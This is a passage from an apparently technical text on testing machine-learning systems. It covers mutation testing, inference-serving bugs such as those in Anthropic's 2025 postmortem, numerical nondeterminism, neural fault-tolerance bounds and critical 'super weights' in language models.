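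Coverage was better at measuring variety. In 30 of 33 comparisons, coverage was highest for inputs from two classes, lower for the same number from one class, and lowest for half as many from that class. In about four fifths of another set of comparisons, real inputs had higher coverage than noisy copies of a small sample of them, even when there were more copies than real inputs. This second result supports coverage as a measure of variety only if the noisy copies are less varied, which Kim and colleagues dispute. They selected 100 images from different clusters of a test set of 10,000 and found that noisy copies of those 100 produced nearly the same distribution of activations as the full set.

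Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide how they generated new inputs. Their program made random changes to texts, such as replacing words with synonyms, and kept an altered text for further changes if it raised coverage. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated inputs led to wrong answers.

| Guidance | Inputs with wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
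| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three criteria together raised the share from 15.9% to 20.5%. That increase helps someone who needs many failing inputs, but it came from the search as a whole and can't be seen from a suite's final coverage value.

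Kim and colleagues note that almost all research on coverage measures success by adversarial examples, but developers also face mistakes in model code and badly chosen training settings. They recommend testing coverage criteria against planted faults.

### Planting a fault

In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of the software under test and puts a small fault in each. These copies are called mutants, and a test suite "kills" a mutant if its tests reveal a difference from the original. Surviving mutants point to something the suite doesn't check.

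*DeepMutation* (2018) was among the first works to apply this to neural networks. A neural network gives the tester three places to plant a fault:

| Place | Examples | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Wrong labels, missing or duplicated examples | Yes |
| Training program | A removed layer, a missing activation function | Yes |
| Trained weights | Altered weights, a blocked neuron | No |

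(Altered weights can also imitate hardware faults, but here they stand in for mistakes in development.)

Skipping the retraining saves a lot of time. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites one comparison in which a tool that alters trained weights produced mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime, which plants faults before training. In another comparison, the difference was about 150 times.

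### When a mutant counts as killed

For ordinary programs, one test with a different output is enough to kill a mutant. This rule would kill almost every neural-network mutant, because retraining changes some answers even without a planted fault (16% of them for the image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues retrained). Even a "mutant" trained in exactly the same way as the original would be killed within the first few dozen images. *D-Score* (2023) cites this randomness as the reason the rule is hard to apply directly to neural networks.

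*DeepMutation* tackles a related problem, which is that a large test set kills nearly every mutant. It counts classes as well as mutants. A test suite kills a class for a given mutant if at least one test input from that class gets the right label from the original and a wrong one from the mutant. The score is

(total number of classes killed, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

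Suppose there are two mutants and two classes, "ripe" and "unripe". A suite that kills both classes for one mutant but only "ripe" for the other scores 3/4, or 75%. Counting each class separately for each mutant makes a perfect score harder to reach, but a single chance disagreement can still kill a class.

Jahangirova and Tonella proposed a statistical rule instead, which *DeepMetis* (2021) describes and DeepCrime uses. The tester trains the original and the mutant several times each, runs the test suite on every copy and compares the two groups of results with a statistical test. The suite kills the mutant only if the difference is larger than retraining alone would plausibly produce.

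### A mutation score for the packing plant

Suppose the plant creates four mutants of its classifier. It trains the original and each mutant ten times, 50 runs in all, and tests every trained copy on the 10,000 photographs. It counts a mutant as killed if a standard statistical test finds a significant difference, at the 5% level, between the mutant's results and the original's.

| Version | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Result |
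|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 0.2 points | |
| A: random labels on a fifth of the training photographs | 96.9% | 0.4 points | Killed |
| B: one layer without its activation function | 98.1% | 0.2 points | Killed |
| C: learning rate ten times too high | 91.2% | 3.0 points | Killed |
| D: wrong labels on a tenth of the striped tomatoes | 98.4% | 0.2 points | Survived |

The learning rate in mutant C sets how far each training step shifts the weights. The mutation score is 3/4, or 75%.

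Mutant D survived because striped tomatoes make up only 2% of the photographs. If the fault lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 85%, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from the effect of retraining. The plant can kill this mutant by adding 1,000 photographs of striped tomatoes and scoring them separately. If accuracy on those photographs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between copies, a gap of 5 points is easy to detect, and the mutation score rises to 100%. *DeepMetis* automates this kind of improvement by searching for inputs that help a test set kill more mutants.

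Real test sets can leave many mutants alive. Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to create 101 mutants of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. CIFAR-10's own test set of 10,000 images killed 44 of them. A second set, which contained images with slight adversarial changes that did not alter the original network's answers, killed 46. Those changes presumably moved the images closer to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the network is more likely to alter the answer. A difference of two mutants is weak evidence that the second set is better. The results also do not show that the standard test set would miss more than half of all serious faults, because some surviving mutants may work as well as the original.

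### Comparing planted faults with real ones

The plant's score is useful only if its mutants resemble mistakes its developers might make. The evidence is fairly good for conventional programs. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies of Java projects and of production code at Google in which tests that killed mutants also tended to detect real faults.

Researchers first had to find out what real faults in neural networks look like. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* draws on 1,059 Stack Overflow and GitHub posts and issues, interviews with 20 developers, and a survey of 21 other developers to check the results. It lists 92 types of fault, including unsuitable network structures, wrongly formatted data, poor training settings and incorrect calls to a software library. It also proposes using the list to plant realistic faults. DeepCrime follows this approach, with 24 kinds of mutation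 derived from real faults.

A tester could also use real faults, but few are available in a form that others can run. When Morovati and colleagues built defect4ML, a collection of reproducible bugs, they could reproduce only about 5.3% of the GitHub bugs they reviewed and 3.3% of those from Stack Overflow. The collection has 100 bugs, 62 from GitHub and 38 from Stack Overflow, and covers 30 types from the taxonomy. Each bug comes with the data and software versions needed to trigger it. The projects' own tests could check the repair for only 13.3% of the GitHub bugs, which suggests that these projects had few tests suited to such faults.

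Collections of "real" faults may not contain exactly the faults that developers had. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked 305 faults from five collections, including 68 from defect4ML. Only 47 (15.4%) used realistic data and matched the original report in their faulty code, repair and training data. In one case, a developer had asked why a network that predicted toxicity never gave negative values. The collection's makers did not have the developer's data, so they arranged the correct answers listed in the post into eight columns and trained the network on those. The copy therefore lacked the measurements from which the original network had learned to predict toxicity.

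Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to run 90 faults and reproduced 49. This group was larger because they dropped the conditions on training data for faults involving the shape of data arrays, where the contents don't matter. These standards are strict, and a fault that differs from its source may still be a plausible mistake, but it no longer counts as evidence of what developers get wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues compared mutants with real faults by checking whether both caused wrong outputs on the same test inputs. They trained each version several times and calculated, for each input, how often the original was right and the faulty version wrong. They derived two measures from these frequencies. Coupling strength measures how often inputs that reveal the mutant also reveal the real fault. Intersection over union compares the inputs that reveal both with those that reveal at least one.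 In a simplified example, a mutant fails on 50 inputs, a real fault on 100, and both on 30. Coupling strength is then 30/50 = 0.60, and intersection over union is 30/120 = 0.25.

On both measures, mutants with faults planted before training, which is the slower method, were significantly closer to real faults than mutants with altered weights. A high score against weight mutants is therefore weaker evidence that a test suite would catch mistakes in data or training code. The comparison is limited, though, because it used faults from four collections, three of which Jahangirova and colleagues criticised. It also left out faults that cause crashes, which is reasonable for a study of wrong outputs. DeepCrime also plants one fault at a time, while real cases often combine several.

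### What each score allows a tester to conclude

High coverage shows that the test inputs produced many different activations. It is little evidence that the suite includes inputs on which the network fails, and no evidence that a tester would notice the failures. Low coverage is more informative, because it can mean that the suite lacks whole kinds of input. Measuring coverage also requires no labels, so the plant could use it to choose a varied set of photographs for people to label, as Ren and colleagues suggest.

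A high mutation score shows that the suite's results would change measurably if someone introduced one of the planted faults. It does not show whether the original already contains faults, because every mutant is compared with the original. If the plant's training set had wrong labels on striped tomatoes from the start, mutants that left those labels alone would share the fault, and the suite could kill all of them without revealing the wrong labels.

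A mutant killed under the statistical rule may still pass the test that the plant uses. The rule compares ten copies of the original with ten copies of the mutant, whereas the plant normally trains one new classifier and checks whether it reaches 98%. Mutant B averages 98.1%, so if its scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of its copies would pass. To measure what it would catch in practice, the plant should count a mutant as caught only if the plant's own pass mark usually rejects that mutant. By that measure, the original suite catches A and C but not B or D, and scores 50%. A separate pass mark of 87.5% on the 1,000 striped tomatoes would reject about 95% of mutant D's copies and accept about 95% of the copies without the fault.

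## Testing the code around the trained weights

The plant's four mutants had faults in the training data, the training program or its settings. None had a fault in the code that runs the finished classifier, which is where the colour channels were swapped. That code is ordinary software, and programmers can test much of it without labelled photographs.

The table lists the main parts of this code in a language-model service, with a real defect in each. The compiler defect comes from *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the routing defect comes from an incident at the AI company Anthropic. The rest come from the inference-engine bugs that Liu and colleagues collected.

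| Part | Job | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Input preparation and tokenizer | Turns a request into tokens | The engine Llama.cpp split strings such as "china" wrongly |
| Numerical kernels | Do the network's arithmetic on a chip | The engine vLLM miscalculated how token positions enter the network |
| Compiler | Translates the network into chip instructions | PyTorch's compiler ignored a programmer's own definition of equality |
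| Sampler | Picks the next token from the scores | Simultaneous jobs in Llama.cpp shared a variable that each needed to itself |
| Request routing | Chooses a server for each request | Short requests went to servers meant for long ones |

A defect in any of these parts can look like a slightly worse model. A network computes an answer from whatever numbers it receives, so a wrongly split word or a badly rounded score still leads to fluent text. The answer may be right, because the rest of the prompt often makes up for one bad token. If the defect affects only some requests, users notice only that the model makes more mistakes than before.

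### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software that serves the models. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and each needs its own optimised code.

The routing bug began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using the coding agent Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to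 the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September.

The corruption bug came from a wrong setting deployed to the TPU servers on 25 August. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer, or code could contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. According to a notice that the software developer Willison quoted at the time, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours, with possible "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling".

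### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third bug was in the sampler. Claude's sampler normally ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 99%, and picks one of those at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the sampler should always pick the most likely token. Each model is spread over tens of chips or more, so ranking the tokens requires combining results from many chips.

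The trouble started with rounding:

1. Claude's models computed the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers. To save time, Google's XLA compiler converted some operations to 32 bits and left others at 16.
2. Operations that should have agreed on the likeliest token could then disagree, and the token sometimes dropped out. As a simplified example, suppose that one operation finds a highest probability of 0.5012 in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens that reach this maximum. If the second operation reads the same probability in 16 bits, it gets 0.5000 and discards the token.
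3. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the likeliest token occasionally went missing at temperature zero, and added a workaround for that case.
4. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to the mixed precision and rewrote the sampling code. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. (The postmortem dates the deployment to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.)
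5. The new code exposed a different fault, in an operation called approximate top-k. This operation finds the k likeliest tokens quickly by accepting some inaccuracy among the least likely of them. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the likeliest token. The workaround had been masking this fault too.

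Dropping the most likely token can do a lot of damage. If "Paris" has a 95% probability after "The capital of France is", dropping it leaves the sampler to choose among tokens that share the other 5%.

The bug was hard to reproduce because its behavior depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug, and later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug on that model. It then switched to exact top-k, which had a much smaller performance penalty than it once did, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

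### Why the evaluations missed the damage

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers made spot checks and tried the change on a small group of users. The company gives several reasons why these checks were not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could answer a benchmark question correctly despite a bad token. The evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine traffic change.

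A benchmark's average score would not have revealed the routing bug, even on live servers. Suppose misrouted requests were 10 percentage points less accurate. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by 0.08 points. In the worst hour, it would fall by 1.6 points. A score near 80% on a 1,000-question benchmark has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from chance alone.

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and that it would run evaluations continuously on production systems. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised better tools for investigating user reports. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests" and by how heavily the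 plans relied on evaluations. His criticism has some merit, since a few lines of code can check whether a sampler keeps the most likely token, though a postmortem is not a full list of a company's tests.

### Tests aimed at such faults

The table gives a judgement of which of the three bugs each kind of test could have caught. The corruption column is the least certain, because Anthropic published few details of that bug.

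| Test | Misrouted requests | Corrupted tokens | Lost likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed input with known output | Yes, with the live routing settings | Only if a chosen input triggers it | Only at an affected batch size |
| Comparison of two implementations | No | Yes, with and without the optimisation | Yes, approximate against exact top-k |
| Property tests of the sampler | No | Only if the fault is in the sampler | Yes, on TPUs at many batch sizes |
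| Schema checks on data | Yes, if servers reject requests of the wrong type | No | No |
| Continuous checks in production | Yes, by counting requests per server type | Yes, by looking for odd characters | Possibly, by recomputing a sample |

**Fixed input with known output.** In *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems*, Yan tests a function that measures how mixed a set of labels is by checking that it returns 0.375 for six ones and two zeros. The packing plant could feed a pure red image to its preparation code and check that only the red channel is full, which would have exposed the swapped channels before any tomatoes arrived. Such a test covers only the chosen inputs, on the machine where it runs. Anthropic's example of the top-k bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a test run on them would have missed the bug.

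**Comparison of two implementations.** Programmers call this differential testing. The tester runs a fast version and a simple, trusted version on the same inputs, and accepts the fast result a if it is close enough to the trusted result b:

|a − b| ≤ t + r × |b|

Here t is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. With t = 0.001 and r = 0.01, a trusted result of 2 allows anything from 1.979 to 2.021. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, but it misses any fault that both versions share, such as a tokenizer that splits a word wrongly in the same way for both. It would also miss misrouted requests if each server ran its own configuration correctly.

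**Property tests of the sampler.** A program runs the sampler on thousands of random score lists and checks rules that must always hold. For example, the most likely token must stay among the candidates, and the sampler must choose it at temperature zero. If a fault affects one list in 10,000, testing about 30,000 lists gives a 95% chance of triggering it. A sampler that passes these tests can still output nonsense if the scores it receives are wrong.

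**Schema checks on data.** A schema specifies the data's required fields, their types and their permitted ranges. Jordan, a maintainer of the training library PyTorch Lightning, recommends similar checks before training, such as whether a classifier's probabilities add up to 1 and whether training examples have leaked into the validation set. Files also need checking. Llama.cpp once converted a broken model file without warning. Schema checks miss wrong data in the right format. The plant's swapped photographs would pass because they have the usual three channels and range of values. Comparing their average red and blue values with those of earlier photographs would probably reveal the swap.

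**Continuous checks in production** send known requests to the live service and monitor its ordinary traffic. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 300 independent test requests have a 91% chance of including at least one misrouted request, which is easy to spot if each reply records the type of server. For text, checks can look for the signs found in Liu and colleagues' collection. Of 102 bugs that produced wrong text, 37 caused garbled characters, 20 meaningless text, 17 differences between runs or systems that should have agreed, 15 abnormal length and 13 repetition. None of these signs would reveal a fluent answer that is just worse, and users may receive wrong outputs before a check raises an alarm.

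### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Comparison is harder because a correct service often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in the 16-bit format BF16. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. In 32 bits, both orders give the same result.

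Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this explanation. In its test, repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time. The article attributes the variation to batch size. Kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a user's answer can depend on other users' traffic. Yuan and colleagues' own experiments fit this account, since they varied batch size and the number and type of GPUs, all of which can change how kernels arrange the sums. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, the choice of sub-network can also depend on the other requests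 in the batch, as *DiFR* (2025) notes.

When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

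Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model in 12 hardware and batch settings. On a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across these settings was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit precision. But the competition has only 30 questions, and on a set of 500 the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

A test that requires identical text will therefore fail on a healthy service, while a loose tolerance can hide a real fault. Thinking Machines warns against raising the tolerance to make a failing test pass. A tester can instead give both implementations the same preceding tokens at every step and compare their scores, so that an early difference in token choice doesn't affect later comparisons. The tester can then accept either of two nearly tied tokens but still report a fault if a token with a 95% probability is lost.

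Another way is to use kernels that add in the same order at every batch size. With these, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Testers can then compare outputs exactly as long as the model, software and chip stay the same. However, if the live service keeps the faster kernels, the test does not run the code users depend on.

### Faults that need a particular history

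A comparison test that calls the compiled and uncompiled programs only once also misses faults that appear on later calls. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied 116 silent bugs in the compiler of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In one, a program should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because it reused an outdated translation of the program.

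Li and colleagues ran five automatic testing tools on 77 of these bugs, and together the tools found 26. All 77 had reached a public release, so this result doesn't measure the share of all compiler faults that such tools catch. The tools often used the right operations but not in the combination or with the values that triggered the bug, so covering every operation was not enough. Tests modelled on past bugs did better at finding new ones. Li and colleagues found 23 this way, and PyTorch's developers confirmed them all. Yuan, Chen and colleagues used a similar method on the part of the compiler that reads Python programs and found another 23, of which developers had confirmed 15.

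Anthropic had a comparable problem in 2026, this time in Claude Code and related products rather than the servers that run the models. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change on 26 March was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The fault passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. To catch the fault, a test would have had to simulate more than an hour of inactivity, continue for several turns and check the stored history after each.

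A routing fault at the software company Sentry also went unnoticed until conditions changed. Dubey's *Seer fixes Seer* describes code that temporarily stopped using any region whose model servers kept failing. The code was never supposed to drop the region where Sentry had reserved capacity, but programmers had added that rule only to the American deployment. When Google's servers began failing in February 2026, the European deployment dropped every region in turn, and 80% to 90% of requests for issue summaries failed. Unlike Anthropic's misrouting, this produced more than 40,000 error messages. If Sentry had tested both deployments with a fixed input of six simulated failures in the reserved region, it would have found the missing rule months earlier.

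## How many failed neurons a network can absorb

Sentry's programmers could list the regions that might fail and write a rule for each, but nobody writes such rules for a network's neurons. For decades, many researchers thought them unnecessary because they expected a trained network to naturally tolerate losing some neurons.

### Where the belief came from

The idea that a network can absorb failed neurons came from biology. Neurons in a brain die without any obvious loss of function, and an artificial network also spreads its work over many simple units. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* reviews the early evidence. Mozer showed that a network could lose units without performing worse. Tai found that the Hopfield network, an early design that stores patterns, could tolerate losses of up to 40%. Belfore and Johnson concluded that the non-critical parts of a neural computer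 do not need to be particularly reliable.

Others disagreed early on. Carter and Segee found that networks do not always tolerate losing units, and Segee later showed that tolerance depends on the training algorithm and even on the network's starting state. Von Seelen and Mallot doubted that networks have any spare capacity, and assumed instead that a network uses all its resources to balance accuracy against computation time.

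In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) ask why designers would include neurons that a network works equally well without. Their answer is that designers know the right output only for the training examples, so they don't know the minimum number of neurons and build networks larger than necessary. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui then calculate how many failures a given surplus can absorb.

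### The worst case for one hidden layer

A crashed neuron outputs 0, while a Byzantine neuron (the term comes from distributed computing) outputs an arbitrary value. A network tolerates N failures if, without retraining, its output stays within ε of the right value for every input, whichever N neurons fail.

With one hidden layer, the output is

F = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

where yᵢ is the activation of neuron i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is the weight that connects it to the output. Suppose the intact network is always within a smaller distance ε′ of the right value. The bound for crashes takes three steps:

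1. A crash of neuron i removes wᵢyᵢ from the sum. Since yᵢ is at most 1, the output changes by at most the size of wᵢ, and so by at most w, the size of the largest weight.
2. N crashes change the output by at most N × w.
3. The damaged network is therefore within ε′ + N × w of the right value. This is no more than ε if

N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

Say the packing plant has a network with 200 hidden neurons that scores ripeness from 0 to 1. Its score is always within 0.04 of the right one, and the plant can accept an error of 0.10, which leaves 0.06 for crashed neurons. The largest weight is 0.02, so the network tolerates 0.06 / 0.02 = 3 crashes. To establish this by testing, the plant would have to try all 1,313,400 combinations of three neurons on every possible input.

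If the plant replaces each neuron with two identical ones at half the weight, the output stays the same and the number of crashes the network is guaranteed to tolerate rises to six, which is still 1.5% of the neurons. But if even one neuron has a weight of 0.07, that number falls to zero, however small the other weights are.

For Byzantine neurons, the limit becomes (ε − ε′) / (C × w), where C is the largest possible gap between the value a neuron sends and the value it should send. (The paper caps the value itself, which is nearly the same if the cap is large.) With C = 10, the plant's network can't tolerate even one Byzantine neuron, and no network can tolerate one if nothing limits the values that neuron can send.

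### What depth does to the guarantee

In a network with L hidden layers, a wrong value passes through every later layer and can grow in each. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound the change in the output by

D = C × Σₗ [ fₗ × K^(L−l) × w_out × Πₖ (Nₖ − fₖ)wₖ ]

Here fₗ is the number of failed neurons in layer l, and K is the steepest slope of the activation function. The product Π runs over the later hidden layers, k = l + 1 to L, where layer k has Nₖ neurons and a largest incoming weight of wₖ. The largest weight into the output is w_out. The network tolerates the failures if D is no more than ε − ε′. A similar formula covers failed connections.

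Each later layer can thus multiply the change by K × (working neurons) × (largest weight). Suppose there are ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, K is 1/4, the largest weight between layers is 0.1 and w_out is 0.02. The factor per layer is 0.25 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5. A crash in the last layer changes the output by at most 0.02. For a crash in the first layer, the bound is 0.02 × 2.5⁹ ≈ 76, which is too large to limit a score between 0 and 1.

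If the largest weight between layers were 0.02, the factor would be 0.5 and the change would shrink before reaching the output. Small weights and gentle slopes therefore help a network absorb failures, but they also make it harder to train, as El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note.

### When neurons fail at random

The worst case assumes that the most influential neurons fail, on the input where they matter most. Hardware faults don't pick their targets in this way. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, instead calculate how likely a harmful change is. They assume that neurons crash independently, each with a probability p of no more than about 1 in 1,000, and that every layer has at least about 100 neurons. They also assume that the network is smooth and that neighbouring neurons compute similar things, so that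 a wider network is a finer-grained version of a narrower one. For crashes in one layer,

mean change in output ≈ −p × Σᵢ gᵢyᵢ
variance of the change ≈ p × Σᵢ (gᵢyᵢ)²

where gᵢ measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in neuron i. The product gᵢyᵢ is roughly what the output would lose if that neuron crashed.

Two toy networks from the paper show why the variance matters as well as the mean. Each has 1,000 neurons with an activation of 1, and each should output 1. One averages all the neurons, while the other copies only the first. If p is 0.001, the mean change in output is −0.001 for both. But the standard deviation is 0.001 for the averaging network and 0.032 for the copying one, because the copying network's output drops to 0 one time in a thousand and is otherwise correct.

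Given these numbers, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the chance of the averaging network losing 0.01 or more is at most 0.001² / (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 1.2%.

This estimate is much less pessimistic because it uses the network's actual responses instead of multiplying the largest weights of every layer. Random losses also even out in a wide layer, where the variance falls as 1/n. The estimate takes about as long as running the network once, whereas an exact calculation would have to consider every combination of crashes.

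### Dropout, regularisation and copies

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, so the network learns to work without them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained small digit-recognition networks with dropout rates of up to 6% and then crashed 5% of the first layer's neurons at random. More dropout in training generally meant smaller deviations after the crashes. They could also use the variance formula to identify which of two networks had trained with more dropout, and the result was wrong for only 3.6% of pairs. The formula for the mean was wrong for 40.8%, not much better than guessing.

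A developer can also reduce the variance directly by adding a penalty proportional to Σᵢ(gᵢyᵢ)² to the training loss, where gᵢ now measures the effect on the loss. In the experiments, this penalty made networks about as resilient as dropout did.

The third option is to run several copies and take the median output. With three copies, the median is off by too much only if at least two copies are. If each copy has a 1.2% chance of being off by too much and the copies fail independently, the chance for the median is about 0.05%. Extra copies don't help if the mean change is itself too large, because all the copies then tend to be off in the same direction.

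None of this gives a universal percentage of neurons that a network can lose. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) suggests a limit of 15% to 20% per layer after training with 50% dropout, on the grounds that such losses already occurred during training. But half the neurons were off in a typical training step, so this argument doesn't explain why the limit should be 15% to 20%.

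### One weight in seven billion

Language models contain parts like the copying network's one useful neuron. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of the model Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, close to guessing, and the model wrote gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. A perplexity of 6 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

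Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight and found between one and six in each model they list. A super weight is usually in an early layer, in the down projection, the matrix that produces the output of the layer's feed-forward block. It multiplies an already large activation and produces an enormous one. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry this activation through the rest of the network almost unchanged. To find a super weight, a tester runs one prompt and looks for a layer where both the input and the output of the down projection have a spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column in the matrix, and the position of the output spike gives its row.

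Losing the enormous activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation, accuracy recovered only to about 50%. Without the super weight, the model was also more likely to predict common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

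### Critical experts, activations and neurons

Later studies found similar concentrations in larger units. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed whole sub-networks, called experts. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the largest activations in several small networks to zero. Both studies compared the damage with the damage from disabling randomly chosen parts.

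| Model | Parts removed | Score when intact | Critical parts removed | Random parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 experts | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 experts | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% |
| Small GPT | 4 activations | 63.5% | 26.0% | 63.7% |
| Small vision transformer | 4 activations | 71.9% | 59.4% | 71.7% |

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical neurons in 21 models. They added noise to a text, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked ones to zero one after another until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B, three of about 1.1 billion neurons were enough to raise perplexity from 10 to 22,400. (The paper's abstract associates this model with a rise of 20 orders of magnitude, but that figure belongs to Gemma-7B.)

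When Qin and colleagues switched off critical neurons, performance collapsed suddenly. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, and it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one critical neuron off, 46% with two off and 0.0005% with all three off. In two smaller models, each with four critical neurons, removing any one, two or three did only mild damage. Switching off neurons one at a time would not have found these sets.

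Some models don't seem to depend on any single weight. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, an experiment from the startup Ceramic, Wesel (2025) found true super weights in only one of four mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3. Wesel suspects that training spread work more evenly among the experts in the other three, but did not test this.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed the two largest down-projection weights and saw no effect. They conclude that the collapse is not universal, but this is weak evidence because a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. One of the models that showed no effect was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where Qin and colleagues had found that removing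 11 neurons together raised perplexity from 12 to 401.

The choice of measure can also hide the damage. After Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, but the model failed every problem in two mathematics competitions.

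### Why random removal misses them

Suppose a tester sets 1,000 randomly chosen weights of Llama-7B to zero, one at a time, and averages the resulting accuracies. The chance that the super weight is among them is about 1 in 7 million. Even if it were, its 35-point drop would lower the average by only 0.035 points. If the tester tried all seven billion weights but reported only the average, the super weight would lower it by about five billionths of a point.

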